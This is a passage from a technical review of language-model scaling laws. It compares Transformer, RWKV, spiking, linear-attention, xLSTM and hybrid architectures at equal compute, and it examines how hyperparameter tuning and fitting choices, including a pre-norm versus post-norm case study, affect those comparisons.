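where $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the number of tokens the model will process after training. Their best dense model at 10²¹ FLOPs has 5.7 billion parameters, so processing 100 billion tokens with it would take 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than the training run. The best model with 32 experts would need half as much. Under a joint budget, mixtures of experts therefore overtake dense models at smaller sizes than they do when only training counts.

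This approach is weak because developers have to guess $D_{\text{inf}}$ before they train the model. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) call such laws impractical for that reason. They instead measure running speed directly and ask which Transformer shape is fastest for a given loss, parameter count and amount of training text.

Parameter count is a poor guide to that speed. In their measurements, Qwen2.5-1.5B ran faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than half the parameters and the same number of layers. The larger model has wider layers and puts a bigger share of its weights in the feed-forward blocks. More of its attention heads share their keys and values, the stored vectors used to process later tokens. All three choices reduce the amount of key and value data the chip must repeatedly read while generating text.

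Wide models with little attention are faster, but going too far in that direction raises the loss. When Bian and colleagues varied the width at a fixed parameter count, the loss followed a U-shaped curve, and the best width grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Varying the split between feed-forward and attention weights also produced a U-shaped curve. Their law takes the best loss that the Chinchilla formula allows for a given size and amount of data, and multiplies it by one correction for width and one for the split.

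Corrections fitted on models with 80 to 297 million parameters were used to design a 3-billion-parameter model. It generated text 42% faster than the Llama 3.2 architecture of the same size and was more accurate when both were trained identically.

The 42% comes from one setup, an Nvidia A100 chip running the vLLM serving program with inputs of 4,096 tokens and outputs of 1,024. Dehghani and colleagues' warning about speed as a measure applies here, because a different chip or serving program could change the figure even if the model stayed the same.

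## Transformer, RWKV and spiking models at equal training compute

Saunders and colleagues compared a standard Transformer, a recurrent network called RWKV, and a version of RWKV that computes with spikes. They ran a separate IsoFLOP sweep for each family and compared the lowest loss each family reached at each compute budget. Tay and colleagues' study, by contrast, used a fixed training length.

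RWKV replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. At each token it lets the old summary fade a little, mixes in information from the new token and predicts the next token from the result. The computation per token therefore stays the same however long the text is, but the model can't look up an exact earlier word once the summary has lost it.

A unit in an ordinary network outputs a number such as 0.83 or −2.1, while a spiking unit outputs only 0 or 1. The spiking unit adds up its input over time, with the running total slowly leaking away, and outputs a 1 when the total crosses a threshold. The next layer can skip a 0, and for a 1 it only has to add a weight, without multiplying. Neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a spike arrives, can turn this into energy savings. But a 0 or 1 carries much less information than an ordinary number, and the jump between them has no useful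 slope for training, so Saunders and colleagues use the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass.

### The gap in two parts

The researchers trained all three families on FineWeb-Edu with a context of 1,024 tokens and 16 sequences per step. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and kept everything else the same. In the table, "dense RWKV" is the same as the spiking model except that its signals are ordinary numbers instead of spikes. Losses are in nats per token.

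| Training FLOPs | Transformer | Dense RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Cost of RWKV backbone | Cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

Replacing the Transformer with RWKV raises test loss by about 0.16 nats at every training compute budget. Replacing RWKV's continuous activations with spikes raises it by another 0.34 nats at the lowest budget and 0.23 at the highest.

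Comparing single runs could easily have given a different answer. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the spiking models with 58, 139 and 376 million parameters had losses of 3.70, 3.44 and 3.56. A poor choice of size can raise the loss by 0.26 nats, which is more than the difference between RWKV and the Transformer. A sweep finds the best size for each family, provided that size lies inside the range tested. Dense RWKV's best size at 10¹⁹ FLOPs was close to the edge of the range, so the researchers trained one larger model to check that the best size was not outside it.

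The dense RWKV sweep also separates the effect of the RWKV architecture from the effect of spiking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, training two kinds of language model with and without a module that routes predictions through human-understandable concepts. The module shifted the scaling exponents by a small fixed amount for each kind of model, and its penalty did not grow with scale.

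The steady fall in the extra loss from spiking is less certain than it appears in the table. An appendix in Saunders and colleagues' paper lists every spiking run, and the best losses at the two middle budgets are 3.441 and 3.256. The table has 3.482 and 3.296, about 0.04 higher, although the parabolas fitted to the same runs also have minima of 3.441 and 3.256. With the lower values, the extra loss from spiking is 0.34, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.23 at the four budgets, so it falls over the first tenfold increase in compute and stays flat over the last step. The paper doesn't list the losses of individual runs for the two baselines, so they can't be checked the same way.

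### The check at 10²⁰ FLOPs

Saunders and colleagues tested their spiking frontier by training one model at ten times their highest compute budget. They used the fitted trends to choose a model with 2.44 billion parameters and about 7.1 billion training tokens. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. Across the four budgets, loss fell by an average of 0.42 nats for each tenfold increase in compute. Had that rate continued, the loss would have been 2.64, so the higher measured loss confirms that the curve flattens.

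The test doesn't show whether the spiking model keeps closing the gap to the Transformer, because there is no Transformer baseline at 10²⁰. The spiking model's loss fell by 0.30 nats between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. The Transformer's loss fell by 0.34 nats between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, and if it also fell by 0.30 between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, the gap would be unchanged.

The fitted floor is another reason for doubt. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the spiking runs gives an irreducible loss of about 2.7 nats, but the Transformer had already reached 2.67 on the same text, so 2.7 can't be the floor for the text itself. Spiking models may have a higher floor of their own, in which case the gap would eventually widen, or the fit may be poor. Saunders and colleagues warn that 19 runs are too few to estimate the formula's five constants reliably.

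### Converting the gaps into compute

Saunders and colleagues report the gaps only in nats. The compute multiples below are our own estimates, interpolated from the Transformer losses in their table.

Suppose another family reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$. Find the two neighbouring Transformer budgets, $C_1$ and $C_2$, whose losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ lie on either side of $L$. Assuming that loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute between them, the Transformer reaches $L$ at

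$$\log_{10} C^{*} = \log_{10} C_1 + \frac{L_1 - L}{L_1 - L_2}\,\left(\log_{10} C_2 - \log_{10} C_1\right)$$

and the compute multiple is $C/C^{*}$.

Dense RWKV reached a loss of 2.835 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The Transformer's loss was 2.878 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 2.671 at 10¹⁹, a drop of 0.207. Matching dense RWKV takes the first 0.043 of that drop, or 21%. The two budgets are 0.523 apart on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and 21% of that is 0.109, which is a factor of 1.28. The Transformer therefore needs about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to match dense RWKV, which used 2.6 times as much.

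The spiking model has a test loss of 3.061 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The Transformer's loss is 3.195 at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 3.012 at 10¹⁸, so it matches the spiking model after 0.134/0.183, or 73%, of the drop between those points. Linear interpolation in log compute gives an increase of 0.383 in log₁₀ FLOPs, a factor of 2.41. The Transformer therefore needs about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the spiking model uses about 14 times as many.

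| Model | Loss | Compute used | Transformer compute for the same loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense RWKV | 3.177 | 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 |
| Dense RWKV | 3.030 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 |
| Dense RWKV | 2.835 | 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 |
| Spiking RWKV | 3.061 | 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |

The other results in the loss table are higher than the Transformer's highest loss, so converting them would require extrapolating the Transformer's loss below 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

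The same interpolation on the dense RWKV frontier gives a compute multiple of 4.2 for spiking alone at 10¹⁹. The RWKV backbone accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

These multiples are affected by a kink in the Transformer's frontier, which falls faster in its last step than in the one before, although it should flatten as compute grows. The loss at 3 × 10¹⁸ is 0.03 nats above a straight line between the lowest and highest budgets. Using that line instead changes the last dense RWKV multiple from 2.6 to 3.0. Random seeds probably don't explain the kink, because repeated spiking runs differed by at most 0.003 nats, but each baseline configuration ran only once.

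### What 6ND leaves out

The compute budgets all come from the rule $C = 6ND$, which is inaccurate for Transformers because it ignores their attention operations, and for spiking models because it counts a spike as a full multiplication.

The attention error understates the Transformer's training compute. The correction for a standard layer is $T/6d$, but Saunders and colleagues don't list the width $d$ of their Transformers. If the widths are similar to those of the best spiking models, 512 to about 1,300, the correction is between 13% and 33%. Even a 33% increase in the Transformer's compute would lower the backbone multiple only from 3 to a little over 2 and the spiking multiple from 14 to about 10. The attention error is therefore too small to explain the gap at a context of 1,024 tokens.

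The rule also overestimates compute for the spiking model, and by more. The researchers found that the share of units firing rises during training towards about 36%. In the forward pass, each weight then needs 0.36 additions on average, compared with two operations in an ordinary network. Calculating each weight's gradient also takes 0.36 additions on average, because the error signal is multiplied by an input that is 0 or 1. But the error signal is made of ordinary numbers, so carrying it back through the matrix still takes two operations per weight. The total is 0.36 + 2 + 0.36, or about 2.7 operations per weight instead of six. On hardware that could take full advantage of the spikes, training would take 2.2 times fewer operations than the rule gives, and the multiple of 14 would fall to about 6.

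The case for spiking models is stronger at inference, which uses only the forward pass. The spiking model does 0.36 additions per weight instead of two operations, so it does 5.6 times less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size. But the Transformer that matches its test loss is smaller. If the best size grows roughly with the square root of compute, a Transformer trained with a fourteenth of the compute has about a quarter as many weights, so the spiking model does only about 1.5 times fewer operations. The energy saving could be larger because additions take less energy than multiplications, but Saunders and colleagues did not measure energy. Ordinary GPUs would not save much, because they multiply by the zeros anyway.

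The study also used a single dataset and a fixed batch size for every family, so some of the differences could come from settings that suit one family better. The largest of the four compute budgets is only 33 times the smallest.

### Longer contexts and the opposite ranking

At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention is no longer a small part of a Transformer's compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, trained models at this length and found the opposite ranking. They compared LLaMA, a Transformer, with three designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length. TNL and cosFormer2 use linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running sum, and HGRN2 is a recurrent network. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text.

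All three linear designs had a lower training loss than LLaMA at the same compute. The fitted curves are $3.709\,C^{-0.0798}$ for LLaMA and $3.479\,C^{-0.0753}$ for HGRN2, the best of the three. The paper doesn't state the unit of $C$, but the fitted model sizes and token counts imply that it is about 10²⁰ FLOPs. At $C = 1$ the curves differ by 0.23 nats, and LLaMA needs 2.2 times the compute to match HGRN2. At $C = 100$, or about 10²² FLOPs, they differ by 0.11 nats, and LLaMA needs 1.7 times the compute.

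Shen and colleagues counted attention explicitly, which multiplies the 6ND estimate of LLaMA's compute by $1 + T/6d$. The best LLaMA at 10²⁰ FLOPs has about 180 million parameters. At a width of 768, which they used for their 160-million-parameter models, $T/6d$ is 8,192/4,608, or 1.78, so LLaMA's counted compute is 2.8 times the 6ND estimate. The linear designs' counted compute is 4% to 9% above the 6ND estimate at this size. Under the 6ND rule, LLaMA would therefore slightly outperform HGRN2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

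The linear models also did better than LLaMA in a comparison that doesn't depend on FLOPs. With 7 billion parameters and the same training text, they had perplexities of 13.5 to 14.1 on WikiText-2, compared with 15.2 for LLaMA. But LLaMA's perplexity depended heavily on its shape. Four 1-billion-parameter versions with different widths scored from 19.8 to 26.5. The three linear models of that size scored 21.0 to 21.7, better than three of the LLaMAs and worse than the fourth. The 2024 study also used the same learning rate for every model. Saunders and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each family and chose the best size at each budget, so their ranking is more trustworthy for short contexts, but the 2024 study covers much larger models.

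The linear models were also worse at retrieving details from long texts, despite their lower loss. Shen and colleagues placed a question and its answer inside a long text and tested whether the models could retrieve the answer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 59.7 on their weighted accuracy measure, and the linear models scored between 20.5 and 30.8. The researchers attribute this to the fixed size of the running summary. The weakness barely affects average loss because few tokens in ordinary text depend on recalling one exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier.

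In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) focused on how to count training compute. They compared the Transformer with xLSTM, a recurrent design descended from the LSTM, training 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and using their own FLOP formulas instead of 6ND. xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget they tested, and its advantage grew as they lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

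The best xLSTM and Transformer models fell close to a single line when loss was plotted against parameter count, so models of the same size reached about the same loss in either family. At equal training compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss because its operations used less compute, which allowed a larger model. Estimating compute as 6ND would hide much of that advantage, and a very short context would remove most of it.

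### Hybrids and the Olmo comparison

Laboratories have mostly settled on hybrids, which use recurrent or linear-attention layers for most of the network and keep a few attention layers for exact recall. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid from the Allen Institute for AI with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers, which keep a small matrix as memory. At each token, a GDN layer partly erases what is stored under a similar key before writing the new value.

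The researchers compared this hybrid with a Transformer and with a network made only of GDN layers. They trained seven sizes of each, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. For each size, they branched five models off one long run, at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, by decaying the learning rate to zero at each point. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to the 35 results for each family and calculated the lowest loss at each compute budget, using $C = 6ND$.

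| Training FLOPs | Transformer | Hybrid | GDN only | Hybrid minus Transformer, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.53 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.10 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.76 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.49 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.10 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

By the same interpolation on the Transformer column, a Transformer would need 1.7 to 1.8 times the compute to match the hybrid's loss at the three lowest budgets. From 10²¹ FLOPs upwards, the intervals for the hybrid's lead include zero.

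These losses are less direct than those from Saunders and colleagues. In the fit, the best hybrids use 3 to 4 tokens per parameter and the best Transformers use fewer than 10 at every budget up to 10²², but no model in the study trained on fewer than 10 tokens per parameter. The frontiers are therefore extrapolations even at budgets where the researchers had many runs, whereas an IsoFLOP sweep trains models on both sides of each minimum.

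The 6ND rule also omits some of the computation in both attention and GDN layers. By the paper's formulas, and assuming attention heads of size 128, it omits more for attention than for GDN once the context is longer than about 2,560 tokens. The rule is therefore biased against the hybrid at longer contexts.

Two large training runs give independent support. Olmo Hybrid 7B needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 7B, the institute's Transformer, to reach the same loss on held-out web text, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. The models are close in size (7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters), although Olmo 3 restricts most of its attention layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. The fitted laws predicted the final losses of both models to within 0.3%. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the error was 1.7%, or 0.03 nats, nearly as large as the hybrid's projected lead at 10²² FLOPs.

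Merrill and colleagues' GDN-only models had a slightly lower loss than their Transformers, which also suggests that RWKV's 0.16-nat penalty doesn't apply to all models without attention. GDN is a newer design than the RWKV version that Saunders and colleagues used, and Merrill's group did not tune the learning rate separately for each family, so either the architecture or the settings could explain why the two studies' results differ.

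Other laboratories report similar leads but publish fewer numbers. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fits curves of training loss against FLOPs and finds that linear-attention hybrids are consistently better than models using only standard attention, but it gives no table of losses. It also notes that the computational savings of linear attention only become pronounced beyond 8,000 tokens. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid with 3 billion active parameters beat full attention on every task tested, under an identical training recipe. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi Linear, has kept the approach in its K3.1 Pro model of November 2026, which uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

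Hybrids do not always reach a lower average loss, however. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fitted scaling laws to seven architectures and compared them at 480 million parameters. The hybrids' validation losses were nearly the same as those of full attention at every amount of training data. The same models differed widely on a separate measure of long-context prediction when training data was scarce, but the gaps shrank with more training.

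## How much tuning a comparison of pre-norm and post-norm Transformers needs

Every ranking of architectures in the previous sections assumes that each family was trained with good hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay. If one family is poorly tuned, its losses are higher than its design could achieve, and the comparison reflects differences in tuning as well as design.

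Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out details needed to repeat the work. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 19 shared analysis code. Li and colleagues also trained Transformers with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and refitted the Chinchilla formula under different choices. The best learning rate for the smallest model was four times the best rate for the largest, and using either rate for every size substantially changed the fitted law. Dropping the models above about 100 million parameters also greatly shifted the predicted best ratio of data to parameters.

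Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, summarize the survey as warning that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. They dispute this and blame poor tuning rather than small size.

### An earlier warning from LSTMs

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) showed how tuning can decide a ranking. It compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs that had beaten it in published results: the recurrent highway network (RHN), which applies several processing steps to each word, and NAS, which was found by an automated search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned all three with their own automatic search at equal parameter budgets. The table gives test perplexities, using the best LSTM depth at each size.

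| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result at 24 to 28M | Penn Treebank, retuned at 24M | WikiText-2, retuned at 24M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first. The researchers think it gained most because the RHN's inventors had tuned their design more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM baseline. The researchers call this imbalance nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. On a third dataset, Enwik8, the LSTM and the RHN were practically tied.

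They also measured how much worse a model performs with settings tuned for a different dataset. A 10-million-parameter LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 on WikiText-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, and 69.1 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. The difference is 0.19 nats, which is larger than the gap between RWKV and the Transformer in Saunders and colleagues' study. At 24 million parameters the difference was 0.15 nats.

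Good tuning took about 1,500 trials for one model. A plain grid with five values for each of six settings would need 5⁶ = 15,625 trials (the paper prints 6⁵, nearly 8,000).

### Random search from 4 to 268 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues trained Llama-style Transformers on FineWeb-Edu at seven sizes, each about twice the last. At every size they randomly drew configurations of seven hyperparameters: the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay, the warm-up length, two optimizer constants and a constant in the rotary position embeddings. They ran 826 to 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at 67 and 134 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million.

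Each run processed 32 tokens per parameter and saved eight checkpoints. The researchers started a short extra run from each checkpoint and lowered the learning rate almost to zero, so one configuration gave losses for eight amounts of training data. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best losses for models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its forecasts on the larger models.

With 4 configurations per model size, the losses followed no visible scaling law. With 16, bad configurations still added too much noise for a reliable estimate. With 64, a clear law appeared, but it extrapolated weakly. With 256, the law was accurate.

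Other refinements improved a law that was already recognizable. Tuning separately for each amount of data halved the mean squared error at 268 million parameters. Letting the learning rate decline during training cut it by 98%, reducing the typical error to about a seventh. Porian and colleagues had found that this decline hardly changes the exponent for the best model size, but forecasting the loss itself is harder.

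With the full recipe, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. At four to five characters per token, that is about 0.014 nats per token, or roughly half a percent of a loss near 3 nats. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 485 published models and found that the best error typically obtained was 4%. Those models came from many groups, and predicting their losses often required longer extrapolations, so tuning may explain only part of the difference.

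### Why undertuning hurts small models most

Lourie and colleagues measured the share of randomly drawn configurations that finish within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at their size. It was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. If the draws are independent, the chance that a search finds at least one such configuration depends only on this share and the number of configurations tried.

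| Configurations tried | Chance at 4M parameters | Chance at 134M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | practically 100% |

The 4-million-parameter model needs four times as many tries for the same chance of success. Even a search that meets this standard may be too crude, because 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, which is larger than many of the architecture gaps in earlier sections.

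Getting closer to the optimum depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly like a bowl. If $\gamma$ directions in the space of settings affect the loss, the settings within a distance $\delta$ of the best loss fill a volume proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. The best of $M$ random tries typically lands where that volume is about $1/M$ of the region searched, so its expected gap to the optimum shrinks as

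$$\text{gap} \;\propto\; M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Lourie and colleagues call $\gamma$ the effective number of hyperparameters and estimate that it falls towards 1 as models get larger. By their calculation, a search that needs 100 runs when $\gamma$ is 2 needs about 14 when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 858 when $\gamma$ is 3.

These counts include only runs that land inside the bowl and ignore random variation between runs. For fully trained models, the researchers treated the best 8% of runs as inside the bowl at 4 million parameters and the best 50% at 134 million. At those rates, getting 100 runs inside the bowl at the smaller size takes about 1,250 draws, and getting 14 at the larger size takes 28. The researchers did not test other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates with model size, which might change how $\gamma$ behaves.

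Poor tuning of small models also distorts forecasts for larger ones, because it makes the fitted slope too steep. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to the losses at four evenly spaced sizes and extrapolates one step further. An appendix by Lourie and colleagues gives the weight of each size in the forecast, and with signs included the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest. If the smallest model's loss is 4% too high, the forecast is about 2% too low, so a design that is hard to tune at small sizes can look as if it scales unusually well. The same error in the largest model's loss makes the forecast 4% too high.

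Many small studies have no way to detect whether their optimization settings favor one model over another. *An Empirical Study of Compute-Efficient Token–Parameter Scaling* used the same optimization settings for Transformers with 1.6 to 18.4 million parameters and trained each configuration once. It found that 10 tokens per parameter gave the best loss for the compute. The 10-token model's loss was 0.028 nats lower than the 5-token model's on scientific text and 0.0027 nats lower on simple children's stories. Both gaps are small enough that settings slightly better suited to one width could have produced them. The paper describes its results as indicative.

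Li and colleagues give what looks like the opposite advice. They recommend a fixed learning rate or a fixed formula, because their fits were less stable when they searched for the best rate at each size. They attribute this to having tried only a few rates, none of which was the true optimum, so each model's rate was off by a different amount. Their explanation agrees with Lourie and colleagues' result for 16 configurations. A light search can add noise without reaching the optimum, while the errors from a fixed rule at least vary smoothly with size.

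### Six parameter counts, six usable laws

Lourie and colleagues tested six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave a reasonable law. A count can include neither, one or both of the input and output vocabulary tables, which are the same size, so it doesn't matter which one is included. Each of these three counts can also include or leave out an allowance for the work done in attention.

A scaling law can forecast well under any count even if its exponent changes with the count, so this does not contradict the shifting exponents in the Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute. The published widths and depths of the seven models show how far apart the counts are.

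| What counts as a parameter | Smallest model | Largest model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.10M | 202M | about 2,000-fold |
| Layers, output layer and attention allowance | 3.5M | 270M | 78-fold |
| Layers and both vocabulary tables | 6.6M | 305M | 46-fold |

Changing how parameters are counted moves the points along the horizontal axis but doesn't change the measured losses. The counts all rise together, so refitting the constants, including the exponent, can compensate for most of the change. If the size penalty falls by the same factor across the seven models, its exponent must be about twice as large when the counts span a 46-fold range as when they span a 2,000-fold range.

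The choice of count therefore matters little for forecasting the loss of a somewhat larger model from the same family. Lourie and colleagues use the middle row for their main results because it makes the $6ND$ rule exact.

Their evidence covers models only up to 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian and colleagues' runs with and without counting the embeddings in $N$, the two laws differed substantially, and the difference grew at larger scales.

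### Two places for the normalization

Lourie and colleagues then applied their method to a question with a known answer. Each attention or feed-forward block in a Transformer computes an update, and the network adds the update to the vector that entered the block. This shortcut is called a residual connection. The network also needs normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size so that their entries don't grow or shrink from layer to layer. With $f$ for the block and $x$ for the vector, the two designs are

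$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$$

A post-norm network rescales the main vector after every block. A pre-norm network rescales only the copy that enters the block, so the main vector has a direct path from the first layer to the last, and the error signal has a direct path back.

The original Transformer of 2017 used post-norm and needed careful tuning. Other researchers moved the normalization in 2018 to make training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. According to Lourie and colleagues, the question was settled only in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm improves the gradients at the start of training.

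The researchers compared the designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Their random search covered nine hyperparameters, including the number of layers and attention heads. Pre-norm got 128 configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so it got the same configurations plus extra ones at the two smaller sizes, for totals of 511, 512 and 128. The extra runs can only lower post-norm's best loss, so the unequal search works against pre-norm. The researchers fitted each scaling law to the two smaller sizes, checked it at 134 million parameters, and ran four diagnostics.

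The researchers first checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. If it had, the lowest losses should follow the statistical pattern that a bowl-shaped optimum produces. The pre-norm losses followed it readily, but the post-norm losses followed it only among the very best runs. At 134 million parameters, the researchers fitted the pattern to the best half of the pre-norm runs but only to the best tenth of the post-norm runs.

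Pre-norm models became easier to tune as they grew, with a larger share of runs ending near the best loss. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed clustered around a worse loss even at the largest size. Someone scaling up a post-norm model would therefore have a higher risk than with pre-norm of choosing bad settings when each run is expensive.

A third check compared loss with accuracy on question-answering tasks. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, and models of both designs and all sizes followed the same trend. This agrees with the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and both findings hold only when the training data stays the same.

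Finally, the researchers tested whether the fitted laws predicted the losses at 134 million parameters. The pre-norm law predicted them very well and the post-norm law reasonably well. The researchers think more tuning would improve the post-norm result.

Pre-norm reached lower losses than post-norm for the same compute over the range the researchers tested, and it was easier to tune in every check that measured tuning. The test wasn't blind, because the researchers already knew which design was better and judged several diagnostics by looking at plots. But the result at the tested sizes doesn't depend much on their judgement, since pre-norm did better with fewer runs.

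### Two poorly estimated floors

Beyond the tested sizes, which design has the lower predicted loss depends on whether the two are assumed to share the same irreducible loss. When Lourie and colleagues gave each design its own irreducible loss, the post-norm scaling law eventually crossed below the pre-norm law. When the two designs shared one, the pre-norm law stayed lower.

For each family, the lowest loss at compute $C$ has the form $E + kC^{-c}$, where $E$ is the irreducible loss. As $C$ grows, the second term approaches zero for both families, and the gap between them approaches $E_1 - E_2$. Extrapolating to much larger compute therefore mostly compares the two irreducible losses, which are the constants hardest to estimate from small models.

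In this case study, the data barely determine the constants $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on training data is $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, which is one number for each model size. Two sizes give two numbers for three unknown constants, so many values of $E$ fit equally well. Adding the third size fixes a value for $E* but leaves no data to check it against, and any error in the three losses affects that value.

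A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Law A has an irreducible loss of 2.0 nats and a compute exponent of 0.100, while law B has a loss of 1.8 nats and an exponent of 0.087. Compute is in multiples of the smallest budget.

| Compute | Law A | Law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0 |
| 32 | 3.416 | 3.426 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3.002 | 3.002 | 0 |
| 10⁶ | 2.502 | 2.457 | 0.045 |
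| 10⁹ | 2.252 | 2.159 | 0.093 |
| unlimited | 2.000 | 1.800 | 0.200 |

Between the 4-million and 134-million models, compute grows about a thousandfold, as it does across the first three rows. Over that range the laws never differ by more than about 0.01 nats, which is as large as the noise in some of Porian and colleagues' loss estimates. An error of that size in the middle loss can move the estimated irreducible loss by 0.2 nats, so two designs that differ by less than that could switch order in the ranking.

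Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in their own runs when they fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data, but their irreducible losses varied widely.

It is reasonable to assume that these two designs share one irreducible loss. They differ only in the position of one rescaling step, and with unlimited size and data both would probably approach the same limit. The assumption would be harder to defend for a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. The shared fit also has a small statistical advantage, because it estimates five size constants from six numbers, while separate fits estimate six from six.

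*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example from much larger runs. It compares two training recipes, Blue and Red, by fitting laws of the form $E + kC^{-c}$ to five models each, trained with up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Blue was better at small scale, and the fitted laws predicted that Red would overtake it at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Red overtook it at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. Blue deviated from its fitted curve after less than a tenfold extrapolation, and the researchers could not find the cause.

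According to the same source, OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed accurate extrapolation over factors of 1,000 or more, though it did not explain the method. Accurate extrapolation over such a range is therefore possible, but a good fit to a few small runs does not guarantee it.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* points out that if the forecasts from two laws are wrong in the same direction, the errors can cancel and the ranking may be right even when each loss is off by several percent. The errors for Blue and Red did not cancel, and a researcher with only the small runs could not have known this.

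### What a small laboratory can afford

Extensive tuning is practical with small models because each run takes little compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, training compute grows with the square of parameter count. A model with 1 billion parameters is about 29 times as large as one with 34 million, so training it once takes as much compute as about 865 runs of the smaller model.

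| Size | Runs that cost as much as one 1B run | Runs in the case study, both designs | Cost in 1B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 65,536 | 639 | 0.01 |
| 34M | 1,024 | 640 | 0.63 |
| 134M | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |

The whole case study used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model, and the check at 134 million parameters accounted for 86% of that. The 1,279 search runs at the two smaller sizes together used less compute than a single run at a billion parameters.

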